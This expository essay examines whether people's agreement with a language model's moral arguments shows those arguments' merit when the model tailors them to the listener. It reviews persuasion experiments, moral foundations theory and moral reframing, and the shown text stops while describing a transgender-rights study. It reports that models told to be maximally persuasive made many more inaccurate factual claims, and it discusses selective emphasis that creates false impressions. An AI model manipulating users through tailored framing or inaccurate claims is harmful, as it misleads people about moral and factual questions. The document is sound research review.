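# Moral arguments tailored to a listener's values, and what the listener's agreement shows

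## Why agreement after an argument is used as a test, and how tailoring complicates it

People bring moral questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user may ask whether it is wrong to lie to a dying parent, or whether a country should change its law on organ donation. The reply usually contains a verdict (that an act or policy is right, wrong, permitted or required) and an argument for it. If the model has information about the user, it can choose an argument to suit them. Researchers often test how well a model reasons about morality by checking whether people agree with it afterwards. That agreement is much harder to interpret when the model chose its reasons for the particular person.

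Endorsement is the listener's stated agreement with a verdict after hearing an argument for it. Merit is how well supported the verdict is, regardless of how anyone presented it. To talk about merit, we need only suppose that moral claims can be mistaken and that some are sounder than others, not adopt a grand theory of moral facts. Elster (2023) makes this point about moral expertise in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*. Because nobody can measure merit directly, the test uses endorsement, which a researcher can count, as a sign of it.

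### The case for asking people

A researcher can check a model's arithmetic against the correct answers, but moral questions have no answer key. Elster uses an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath to make this point. If two forecasters disagree about tomorrow's rain, anyone can look up how often each has been right before, but no later event shows that a piece of moral advice was correct. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, draw the same contrast with medicine. Two dermatologists who disagree about a mole can order a biopsy, and if they disagree about treatment they can consult their profession's standards of care. Moral philosophers disagree about cases, principles and what morality is, so a researcher cannot simply rely on a consensus among them. Elster concedes that the contrast is partly one of degree, because non-moral advice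 can also be hard to check. For example, unemployment may fall after an expert's favoured policy without the policy having caused it.

Agreement is one substitute for the missing track record. Elster discusses a proposal by another philosopher, Enoch. Under this proposal, someone who has thought hard about a moral question and feels sure of the answer can see which supposed experts reached the same answer, and trust them on questions she has had no time to think through. Asking people whether they agree after they have heard an argument extends the idea to questions they had not made up their minds about.

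Another reason to expect a good moral judge to win agreement is that someone who sees further than others in moral matters has presumably noticed something they missed, such as a person the decision harms or a difference between two cases that look alike. The judge should be able to point it out. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes up a definition from the philosopher Jäger, on which an epistemic authority must know more than the other person and be able and willing to help. Anthropic similarly hopes, in the guiding document for its model Claude, that where Claude sees "further and more truly" than people do, it will help them see better too.

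Something like this does seem to happen. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment on how people's moral decisions shift when they learn a group's or an AI model's answer. One participant recalled thinking an option was categorically wrong until the AI added that everyone involved had been in the same position. Another re-read the question and decided that their own answer was more moral. The test needs listeners who can both change their minds in response to a new point and keep their own answer if they still think it is right after reconsidering.

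The test also needs listeners who judge the argument themselves. Elster, following the philosopher Alison Hills, distinguishes people who accept an expert's conclusion only if the argument seems sound from people who accept it because the expert gave it. Agreement of the second kind adds no support for the conclusion beyond the expert's word. Elster also thinks some moral arguments are too complex for non-experts to assess, so non-experts can agree only by deferring.

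People can value agreement for political reasons rather than as a test of merit. Schuster and Kilov separate epistemic reasons for accepting an AI system's output (it is likely to be correct) from political ones (it came out of a fair procedure). Voters on the losing side of an election, for example, have a political reason to accept the result even if they remain sure that the winners are wrong.

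### Endorsement in experiments

Before ChatGPT, Allen and colleagues proposed a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which a judge decides whether a human's or a machine's answers are more moral. The machine passes if its answers are judged at least as moral as the human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why some act was or was not wrong, without yet telling them that a computer had written any. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a university student wrote the other. Participants said which passage they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous, among other comparisons. Their answers favored GPT-4 on almost every measure.

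*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people evaluated advice on 50 dilemmas and rated the model's as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but not more nuanced.

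Ratings of moral arguments reflect how people perceive them, which depends on more than the quality of the reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's advantage in such ratings to style. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models, regardless of size, overwhelmingly write in the language of high principle, which one scale of moral development ranks highest. In some of them, the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

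Knowing who wrote the advice also affects which advice people prefer. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) showed people advice from Appiah and GPT-4. Among people told which was which, 53.2% preferred Appiah's advice, compared with 46.3% of those who weren't told.

An experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, poses a bigger problem for the test. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing. When the advice came from ChatGPT with an argument, 70% of those advised to push thought pushing was right, against 27% of those advised not to. Other participants saw only ChatGPT's recommendation,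 and the figures were 77% and 23%, not statistically different from those with the argument. People can therefore agree after reading an argument that played no part in their agreement. This doesn't show that moral arguments never change minds, since the transcripts date from December 2022 and a current model may well argue better.

One partial remedy is to ask about the reasons separately. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked participants whether they agreed with a yes-or-no judgment and whether they agreed with its written justification, but then averaged the two answers into one score. Separate scores are worth keeping because the two answers can differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared people and models on 500 moral items and found that several models often matched the human majority's verdict but gave different reasons. The models wrote more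 about harm, safety and respect, while the people wrote more about promises and trust. A listener can likewise agree with a model's verdict but reject or ignore its argument.

### One policy, three listeners

The texts in these experiments were generic arguments, meaning that each writer argued for a verdict without information about the reader. Tailoring means choosing or wording an argument based on what the speaker knows about the particular listener.

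Organ donation is a convenient example. Under presumed consent, the law treats a person who dies in circumstances that allow donation as a donor unless they registered an objection while alive. Suppose the disputed verdict is that a country should adopt this rule, and a model discusses it with three people. One cares most about suffering, one about liberty and one about community. The arguments in the table are invented for illustration, and a defender of either side could improve on them.

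| The listener cares most about | For presumed consent | Against presumed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Patients suffer and die while they wait for organs, and a rule that supplies more organs would spare many of them. | A family that learns, hours after a death, that doctors may take organs from someone who never agreed suffers a second blow. |
| Liberty | Anyone who objects can opt out, and people who wanted to donate but never filled in a form at last get their wish. | A person's body belongs to that person, and the state may not read silence as permission. |
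| Community | Any of us may need a transplant one day, so neighbours should stand ready to give as they would hope to receive. | Donation binds a community together because it is a gift, and a default rule turns the gift into a levy. |

Each value can support arguments on both sides of an issue. Elster argues, in the context of policy advice, that a set of moral values does not fully determine which concrete positions follow from it. He uses this point against the suggestion that moral experts could avoid controversy by working out only what follows from the values politicians already hold. Similarly, learning that a listener prizes liberty can help a model find an argument, but it does not settle which verdict the model should argue for.

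Suppose, unrealistically, that each argument in the middle column persuades the listener in its own row and leaves the other two unmoved. A model that gives everyone the same one of these arguments persuades one listener in three, while a model that gives each listener the matching argument persuades all three, even though nothing about presumed consent has changed. The listeners' agreement shows that the second model had an argument that would persuade each of them, which is a weaker claim than that the reasons, taken together, support the policy. If the arguments in the right-hand column work equally well, the model could have persuaded all three of the opposite verdict.

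Tailored arguments still deserve consideration, because they can help a listener notice something she has missed. A good teacher also picks the explanation that addresses a particular pupil's confusion. The listener who worries about liberty may have overlooked the people who wanted to donate and never got round to registering, and she would not have learned about them from a generic argument about hospital waiting lists.

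### What the speaker fits, and to what

A speaker can fit four things to a listener, and each affects the value of the listener's endorsement differently. The most obvious is the choice of reasons. The model may tell one listener about patients on the waiting list and leave out liberty. Or it may give every listener the same reasons but vary the emphasis, with a page on the waiting list for one and a sentence for another. The wording can also change while the reasons and emphasis stay fixed. For example, "you remain free to opt out" and "you are a donor unless you object" describe the same rule.

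The facts a model asserts are a separate matter. A model might tell a listener who cares about suffering how many patients die waiting, and tell a listener who cares about liberty how short the opt-out form is. Both statements can be true, in which case only the selection of facts is tailored. If the model tells one listener that relatives will keep a veto under the proposal and tells the other that they will not, it has told one of them something false. A selection of true statements can still mislead, and Anthropic's document lists selective emphasis and technically true statements among the ways of creating false impressions that Claude should avoid. Facts also need separate treatment because they persuade. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that in a large British study, models became more persuasive when they packed in more facts, whereas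 fitting answers to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect.

A model can get the information it uses for tailoring from three sources. One is personal data, such as age, politics or personality, which the model may receive before the conversation begins, as GPT-4 did in a debate experiment. Tailoring based on such data, usually at scale, is called microtargeting. These data don't directly show what a person values, so the model has to infer it, and may wrongly infer that an older conservative cares more about community than about suffering.

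Tailoring an argument takes less guesswork when the listener has stated her values. She may say what matters most to her, or fill in a questionnaire on moral foundations, which are the kinds of moral concern that one psychological theory distinguishes (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, and purity). Defending a position by appealing to values the listener already holds is called moral reframing.

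The source of information that experimenters find hardest to control is what the listener says during the conversation. If she mentions that her brother died waiting for a kidney, any sensible reply will take account of it. Even a model that knew nothing about her at the start is then tailoring its arguments, perhaps more closely than it could from a list of her demographic details. So an experiment that withholds personal data from a chatbot but lets people talk with it freely has not necessarily compared tailored arguments with generic ones.

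### Three readings of an endorsement

Suppose the listener who cares most about liberty hears the argument about opting out and then says her country should adopt presumed consent. Her agreement might be evidence that it should, because the argument may have shown her a reason for the policy that she had missed and that applies regardless of who is listening.

Her agreement might instead be evidence that the verdict fits her values. Presumed consent may be what a person with her priorities would settle on after thinking it through. That leaves open whether her priorities are good ones, and whether someone with other priorities should accept the verdict. Some proposed systems are designed to produce this kind of fit. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* describes software that takes moral criteria as instructions and works out advice from them,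 so that the same criteria and relevant facts yield the same advice. If a user endorsed the advice after thinking it over, that would be some sign that the software had worked as intended, whether or not the criteria were good.

She may instead have agreed because of the framing, responding to the thought that she would remain free to choose. If the model had opened with the state treating her silence as permission, she might have agreed just as readily that the country should reject presumed consent. These explanations can be true together, since a correct conclusion may also suit her values and be well worded. A researcher who recorded only that she agreed cannot tell how much each contributed.

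## Whether knowing the listener makes a model more persuasive

Tailoring matters to researchers who treat agreement as a sign of merit mainly if tailored arguments win more agreement than generic ones. Researchers can measure the difference by having the same model argue for the same position to two comparable groups, giving it information about the people in only one group, and comparing how far each group's views shift. Most such tests have used political issues or charity appeals, and most have given the model personal data such as age and party affiliation. One often-repeated figure comes instead from comparing a model that had personal data with humans who did not.

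### A debate with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 adults in the United States take part in short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these answers to craft arguments that were more likely to persuade that person. They sorted thirty debate topics into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them were. Combining the two kinds of opponent, two levels of information and three groups of topics gave twelve conditions, each with 50 debates.

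The topics were political and social, and some raised moral questions directly. The researchers' earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives an example for each level of opinion strength. People had fairly weak opinions on whether the penny should stay in circulation, stronger ones on whether scientists should use animals for research, and the strongest on whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

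Each participant rated her agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before learning which side the researchers had randomly assigned her to argue. She and her opponent then had four minutes for opening statements, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Afterwards, she rated her agreement again.

To measure persuasion, Salvi and colleagues converted each rating into a score for agreement with the opponent's side. The score is the rating itself for participants who argued against the proposition, and 6 minus the rating for those who argued in favour. If a participant defended school uniforms and her rating dropped from 4 to 3, her score rose from 2 to 3, one step toward her opponent. The main outcome is the odds that the score exceeds a given level after the debate, adjusted for the first rating. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

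The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. The 95% interval is roughly the range of values compatible with the results.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human without personal data | (baseline) | |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
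| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only the interval for GPT-4 with personal data excludes zero. Humans given the data did slightly worse than those without it, though chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers point out that these people had to read a profile and use it within the same few minutes.

GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans on topics where people had weak or moderate opinions. On topics where they had strong opinions, its estimated advantage was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. Each group of topics had only 50 debates per kind of opponent, so it remains unclear whether strong opinions resist this kind of persuasion.

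Participants also argued a side themselves, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move toward it. Salvi and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which people's opinions hardened when they expressed them or met disagreement. A participant who spends ten minutes defending school uniforms may come to favor them more, so an opponent who only keeps her opinion from shifting counts as comparatively persuasive. Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice is in a different position, since nobody has told her what to argue.

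### From odds to a headline

Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* described GPT-4 as 64.4% more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information. The 64.4% is actually how often, excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent when a debate against GPT-4 with personal data was compared with a debate against a human without it. The human was more persuasive in the other 35.6%. With no advantage on either side, GPT-4 would have won 50% of these comparisons. Dividing 0.644 by 0.356 gives about 1.81, which is the 81.2% increase in odds.

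An 81.2% increase in odds is also much less than an 81.2% increase in the number of people persuaded. Suppose 40 in 100 people who debate a human finish above some level of agreement with their opponent. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.21, or about 55 people in 100, an increase of a little over a third.

Neither figure isolates the effect of personalization, because GPT-4 had the personal data and the human opponent did not. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. In the original article, Salvi and colleagues reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with the data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In their *Author Correction* (September 2026), they report that a calculation error produced this result. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds with personal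 data, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). If personal data made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100.

The corrected estimate, converted into wins in the same way, is about 60 in every 100 unequal comparisons, with an interval from 49 to 69. Personal data could therefore have no effect or a large one. The researchers now write that they can't conclusively establish an added advantage from personalization, because the study had only 150 debates in each of the two conditions. Someone who already had good reason to think that tailoring works could fairly count the result as weak support, but it can't establish the point alone.

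The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 uses personal information more effectively than humans do. The point estimates fit that claim, with access to the information associated with higher odds for GPT-4 and lower odds for humans, but neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The misreading also appears in the research literature. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. That reading attributes the entire difference between GPT-4 and a human to personalization. The experiment the paper describes can't show how much personalization adds, because all the persuading models received participants' profiles.

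*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093, though results varied a good deal between studies. The meta-analysis does not estimate what tailoring adds, because only one of its twelve comparisons, from Salvi and colleagues, used personalization. It also leaves out most of the newer evidence, since it covers only papers available by 22 May 2025.

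In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested political messages on 4,955 people. GPT-4 wrote some of them in the language of an American party and with its beliefs. GPT-4 rivalled the human experts and beat them on some issues, but its partisan messages were not significantly more persuasive than its ordinary ones. The partisan voice therefore probably doesn't explain how GPT-4 kept up with the experts.

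### The same model with and without information

Some early experiments compared tailored and generic messages from a model, with mixed results. Salvi and colleagues summarize three of them in their working paper. Matz and colleagues found that personalized messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than generic ones across several domains and psychological profiles. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT reword political advertisements to suit the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and found the tailored versions slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's prompts and found no significant benefit, although the messages were persuasive in general. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes a similar result from Argyle and colleagues, who found that personalized messages were only modestly more persuasive than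 a well-written generic one.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues later reported a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments in the United Kingdom with a total of 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model tried to move them toward a position the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

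The researchers tried three methods of personalization. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating, and her written explanation of it, into the model's prompt. The second was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples, in this case ones that included participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political details. The third gave all of this information about the participant to a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will persuade best.

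Across methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so personal information probably helps a little, but no method in any experiment added more than one point. By comparison, the average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points.

The researchers used the same scale to measure the effect of other changes.

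| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence, instead of only to be as persuasive as it can | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |
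| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o) and 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |

Using a reward model is one kind of post-training, the further training or adjustment developers apply after a model's initial training on text. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. But fine-tuning open-source models on persuasive conversations had no significant effect, and a reward model added only 0.63 points on average to models that companies such as OpenAI had already post-trained. Still, the choice of instructions or model version often mattered several times as much as information about the listener.

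### Facts, including false ones

The instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best of those Hackenburg and colleagues tried. Telling a model to use moral reframing worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Personalization increased persuasion by about as much as one and a half extra claims would at that rate. This is a correlation across different instructions, so adding a claim to a given conversation might not have this effect.

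The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, after confirming on a subset that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate overall, but claims tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% compared with 70% in one experiment and 72% compared with 82% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than its predecessor but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

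This doesn't show that the falsehoods made the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told the model Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers think it more likely that models make more errors as they produce more factual claims.

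Combining the most persuasive settings also leads models to make more inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with the best combination of instructions, training and personalization would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. In these settings, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

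Few listeners can check many claims during a conversation. Suppose someone comes to favour presumed consent for organ donation because a model gave her a false figure for how many lives it would save. Her agreement may be a sensible response to what she heard, but it is poor evidence for the policy. This is as true of generic arguments as of tailored ones, so removing all personal data from a model's prompt does not by itself make people's agreement trustworthy.

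### Messages for the right and the wrong reader

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared tailored and generic messages in a setting where agreeing meant giving up money. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to different cancer research charities. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half.

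Some posts were generic, and some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, political side and religiosity. Others were tailored to a different kind of reader, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants did not know who had written a post or whether it was tailored.

In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts tailored to someone else raised less. In the second, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a post tailored to someone else. The difference between tailored and generic posts was statistically significant, but with a ten-cent bonus it amounts to about a quarter of a cent per post.

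These averages cover posts by both people and GPT-4.5. The researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment but recruited new human writers, who now wrote for people like themselves and could win ten dollars for an effective post. Better tailoring by the model therefore can't explain the new result, although the model's posts might have worked better on the new participants. The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between human and model posts.

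Participants also rated each post's persuasiveness on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's tailored posts scored 4.93, its generic posts 4.94 and its posts tailored to the wrong reader 4.55. Tailoring therefore gave no advantage over a generic post, but a bad match made a post less persuasive. Without the generic posts for comparison, the gap of 0.38 between the right and wrong reader could be mistaken for a benefit of tailoring. A model that guesses a listener's concerns from her age and politics risks being less persuasive than a generic post whenever it guesses wrong.

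### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the studies. The corrected interval from Salvi and colleagues is wide enough to include a small effect like the one in the British study. The two studies used different scales, so their estimates aren't directly comparable, but they don't contradict each other. The British study gives the better estimate for political conversations because it is much larger.

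How much it helps to know the listener also depends on the strength of the generic argument. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little room, it helps to know which reason will interest the listener. In the British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it was instructed to use facts, so it could offer something relevant to almost anyone. In the earlier example of presumed consent, the generic model gave all three listeners the same single argument. If it had given each of them all three arguments, it might have persuaded them all without knowing anything about them.

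Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4's arguments with and without personal data and found very similar distributions of length, tone, analytical style and other features. They suspect that any advantage from personal data came from which issues GPT-4 raised. The similarity in language is some evidence for this, but they describe the mechanism as an open question.

Caffier and colleagues' results are harder to explain in this way. Their posts were limited to 280 characters, which leaves little room for more than one reason, yet GPT-4.5's tailored posts were rated no better than its generic ones. The topic may explain this. Tailoring can only help if different people respond differently to the same message, and Salvi and colleagues note that some earlier research disputes that they do. People of different ages and political views may need much the same reasons to support cancer research. They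 are less likely to need the same reasons on the use of race in college admissions, but strong opinions on such a topic may also be harder to change.

Giving models better data about participants did not produce large effects in the British experiments. Besides demographic details, the models received participants' own explanations of their initial views. But a person's explanation of her opinion on a tax or a hospital policy is not a statement of her moral values, so the effect of matching arguments to those values in a dialogue needs separate evidence.

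The answer can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality during conversations about giving to charity. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. Caffier and colleagues likewise found only a moderate correlation between how persuasive people rated a post and how much they gave. People may therefore rate a tailored message more highly without being any more likely to act on it or change their minds.

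In the British experiments, the models could respond to what people said during the conversation whether or not they had prior information about them. The gain of 0.43 points is therefore what prior information added to a conversation that was already partly tailored. Conversation added about three points over a written message, and some of that may come from answering the particular person. But the conversations also lasted nine minutes on average and gave the model room for more facts than a 200-word message, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from tailoring.

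## Fitting arguments to a listener's moral values

A person's age and political party are only indirect clues to what she cares about. Such data helps models little, but knowing her moral values might help them more. Psychologists were testing arguments matched to people's values years before chatbots could write them. Many of these psychologists, and some of the researchers who now use chatbots, describe those values using moral foundations theory.

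### Moral foundations theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004. At the time, many psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages in a person's reasoning about justice. Haidt argued that people usually judge by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He and Joseph suggested that evolution has prepared all humans for a few kinds of moral intuition, which each culture then develops in its own way.

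The standard version has five foundations. Care covers suffering and protection from harm, and fairness covers equal and reciprocal treatment. Researchers call these two the individualizing foundations because they concern how people treat individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which concern holding a group together and keeping it in order. Haidt later proposed liberty as a sixth, but the usual questionnaire doesn't measure it, so the scores of the listener in the organ donation example wouldn't clearly show that she cares most about liberty.

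The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, has two parts. In the first, people rate how relevant certain considerations are to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or showed a lack of respect for authority. In the second, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history", which counts toward loyalty. Their answers give them a score on each of the five foundations. In the United States, liberals tend to score higher on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives score about equally on all five. An appeal to care or fairness therefore has some chance of persuading almost anyone.

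Critics question whether a model can use these scores to identify what a listener values. Kurt Gray and other psychologists argue that the foundations all reflect a single concern about harm, though the theory's founders disagree. Other critics point out that the questionnaire asks people to rate abstract principles, while the theory is about their intuitions. Someone may rate respect for authority highly but seldom think of it when judging a real dispute. The questionnaire also works somewhat differently for religious and non-religious people, and for Black and white respondents. A revised version from 2023 separates fairness into equality and proportionality (whether people get what they have earned), and seems to work better across cultures.

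In 2019, Hatemi and colleagues used data that followed people over time and found that political ideology predicted later moral foundation scores, but not the reverse. If people pick up the values of their political side, an argument fitted to a conservative's loyalty score may work because it sounds conservative. Her agreement would then show that the model had made the verdict sound like something her side believes, and would be little evidence that loyalty supports it.

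### How moral reframing works

In moral reframing, a persuader defends the same verdict with different reasons, chosen to fit the listener's values. He learns which values she holds from a questionnaire or from what she says, and looks for one that people don't usually connect with the verdict. He then has to give a plausible reason why that value supports the verdict, without appealing to values she doesn't share.

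*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) uses an individualizing argument and a binding argument for universal healthcare. The familiar individualizing argument is that the American system is unjust and that everyone, not only the rich, should have access to doctors and medicine. The binding argument is that universal healthcare would rid the country of infectious diseases that uninsured people spread, and would keep it strong against its enemies. The binding argument also includes a factual claim about how diseases spread, so an experiment that compares the two varies the factual claims as well as the values.

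Matching an argument to a listener's values matters only if the more persuasive argument depends on the listener, so testing it takes at least two arguments and two kinds of listener. Suppose a loyalty argument moves conservatives by 6 points and a fairness argument moves them by 3. The loyalty argument may be more persuasive in general. If it also moves liberals more than the fairness argument does, knowing the listener's values wouldn't have helped the persuader choose between them.

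Researchers also need to compare matched arguments with a generic one. Matched arguments may beat mismatched ones only because a mismatch makes an argument less persuasive, as in the charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues.

### Experiments with written arguments

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer ran the founding experiments on moral reframing, published in 2015 as *From Gulf to Bridge*. They tested arguments for four political stances, on issues including universal healthcare, military spending and same-sex marriage. They expected liberals to respond only to arguments from care and fairness, and conservatives only to arguments from loyalty, authority and purity. They analyzed each stance separately, and the results were mixed. Jansson and Strimling read the results as support for reframing, but think they left open whether conservatives also respond to care and fairness. The questionnaire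 results suggest that conservatives should, as Feinberg and Willer acknowledged.

Later experiments tested the method on support for politicians. In one that Jansson and Strimling describe, a loyalty argument against Donald Trump reduced conservatives' support for him more than a fairness argument did, but the two arguments had no significantly different effect on liberals. Against Hillary Clinton, a fairness argument worked better than a loyalty argument among liberals, and there was no difference among conservatives. In another experiment, progressive candidates who used binding language gained support from conservatives and lost none from liberals. Jansson and Strimling suggest that such language may work partly because it is unexpected and makes the candidate seem less of an outsider. A conservative who comes to support a candidate for these reasons may not have considered the argument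 at all.

Changing mainly the wording had less consistent effects. Another research team restated political positions in single sentences that used the language of each moral foundation and differed more in phrasing than in content. Both liberals and conservatives moved toward the liberal positions, but only conservatives moved toward the conservative ones. When the position was liberal, liberals responded to binding language about as much as to individualizing language, although they report caring less about binding values.

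Jansson and Strimling tested whether care and fairness arguments persuade everyone while binding arguments persuade only conservatives. They asked 375 people for their opinions on nine issues before and after reading either kind of argument, or no argument. The arguments supported stances that did not all belong to one political side, including opposition to pornography, extramarital affairs and police violence, and support for military spending and same-sex marriage. The two arguments for each stance were short and of similar length.

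As predicted, conservatives changed their opinions after either care and fairness arguments or binding arguments, and liberals did so only after care and fairness arguments. People's foundation scores also predicted which kind of argument moved them. This is some of the better evidence that values matter to persuasion, because the researchers measured each person's change of opinion and used several issues. It also suggests that tailoring may often be unnecessary, because a persuader who knew nothing about his audience could expect care and fairness arguments to move both liberals and conservatives. An earlier analysis of 74 moral issues over 44 years fits this idea. The balance of care and fairness arguments for and against a position explained more than half of the variation in how quickly public opinion moved, and binding arguments explained very little.

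Other tests have found no benefit from matching. *Green and good* compared climate messages that matched or did not match people's moral foundations. Matched messages did not increase support for climate policy, and people did not find them more effective, though they did find mismatched messages less effective. In *The Poverty of Moral Foundation Messaging* (2026), Hawkins, Karpowitz and colleagues found no evidence that reframing political positions around moral foundations shifted support among liberals or conservatives.

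These failures are evidence against the view that reframing reliably works, but they don't show that matching is useless in general. Jansson and Strimling cite a meta-analysis of many kinds of message matching, which found that messages matched to their audience can change attitudes, intentions and behavior, especially when they match people's goals, beliefs and values. Moral foundations are only one way of describing what someone values, and perhaps a crude one. A listener who scores high on loyalty may be loyal to her family, her union or her country, and an argument about military strength won't appeal to all of these loyalties equally.

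People may also dislike an argument for a position they already hold. Dolan (2026), in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, describes research in which liberals were less willing to share a cause on social media if the message appealed to conservative values, even though they agreed with the cause. The number of posts they shared would therefore have understated their agreement with the cause.

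### A conversation about transgender rights

Written arguments can't respond to the listener, and most experimenters wrote one version for a whole political group. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (manuscript, March 2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues had GPT-4o argue with each person using her questionnaire answers. They preregistered the experiment, meaning that they recorded their plans beforehand.

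The topic was transgender rights. The policy questions were whether transgender people deserve the same rights and protections as other Americans, whether legal protections for gay and lesbian people should also apply to them, and whether Congress should pass laws against job discrimination. The model could also bring up more specific issues in the conversations, such as which bathrooms people may use. Americans disagree about several of these policies. The researchers describe their aim as reducing prejudice, but the experiment measures movement toward one side of the debate and can't show which side is right.

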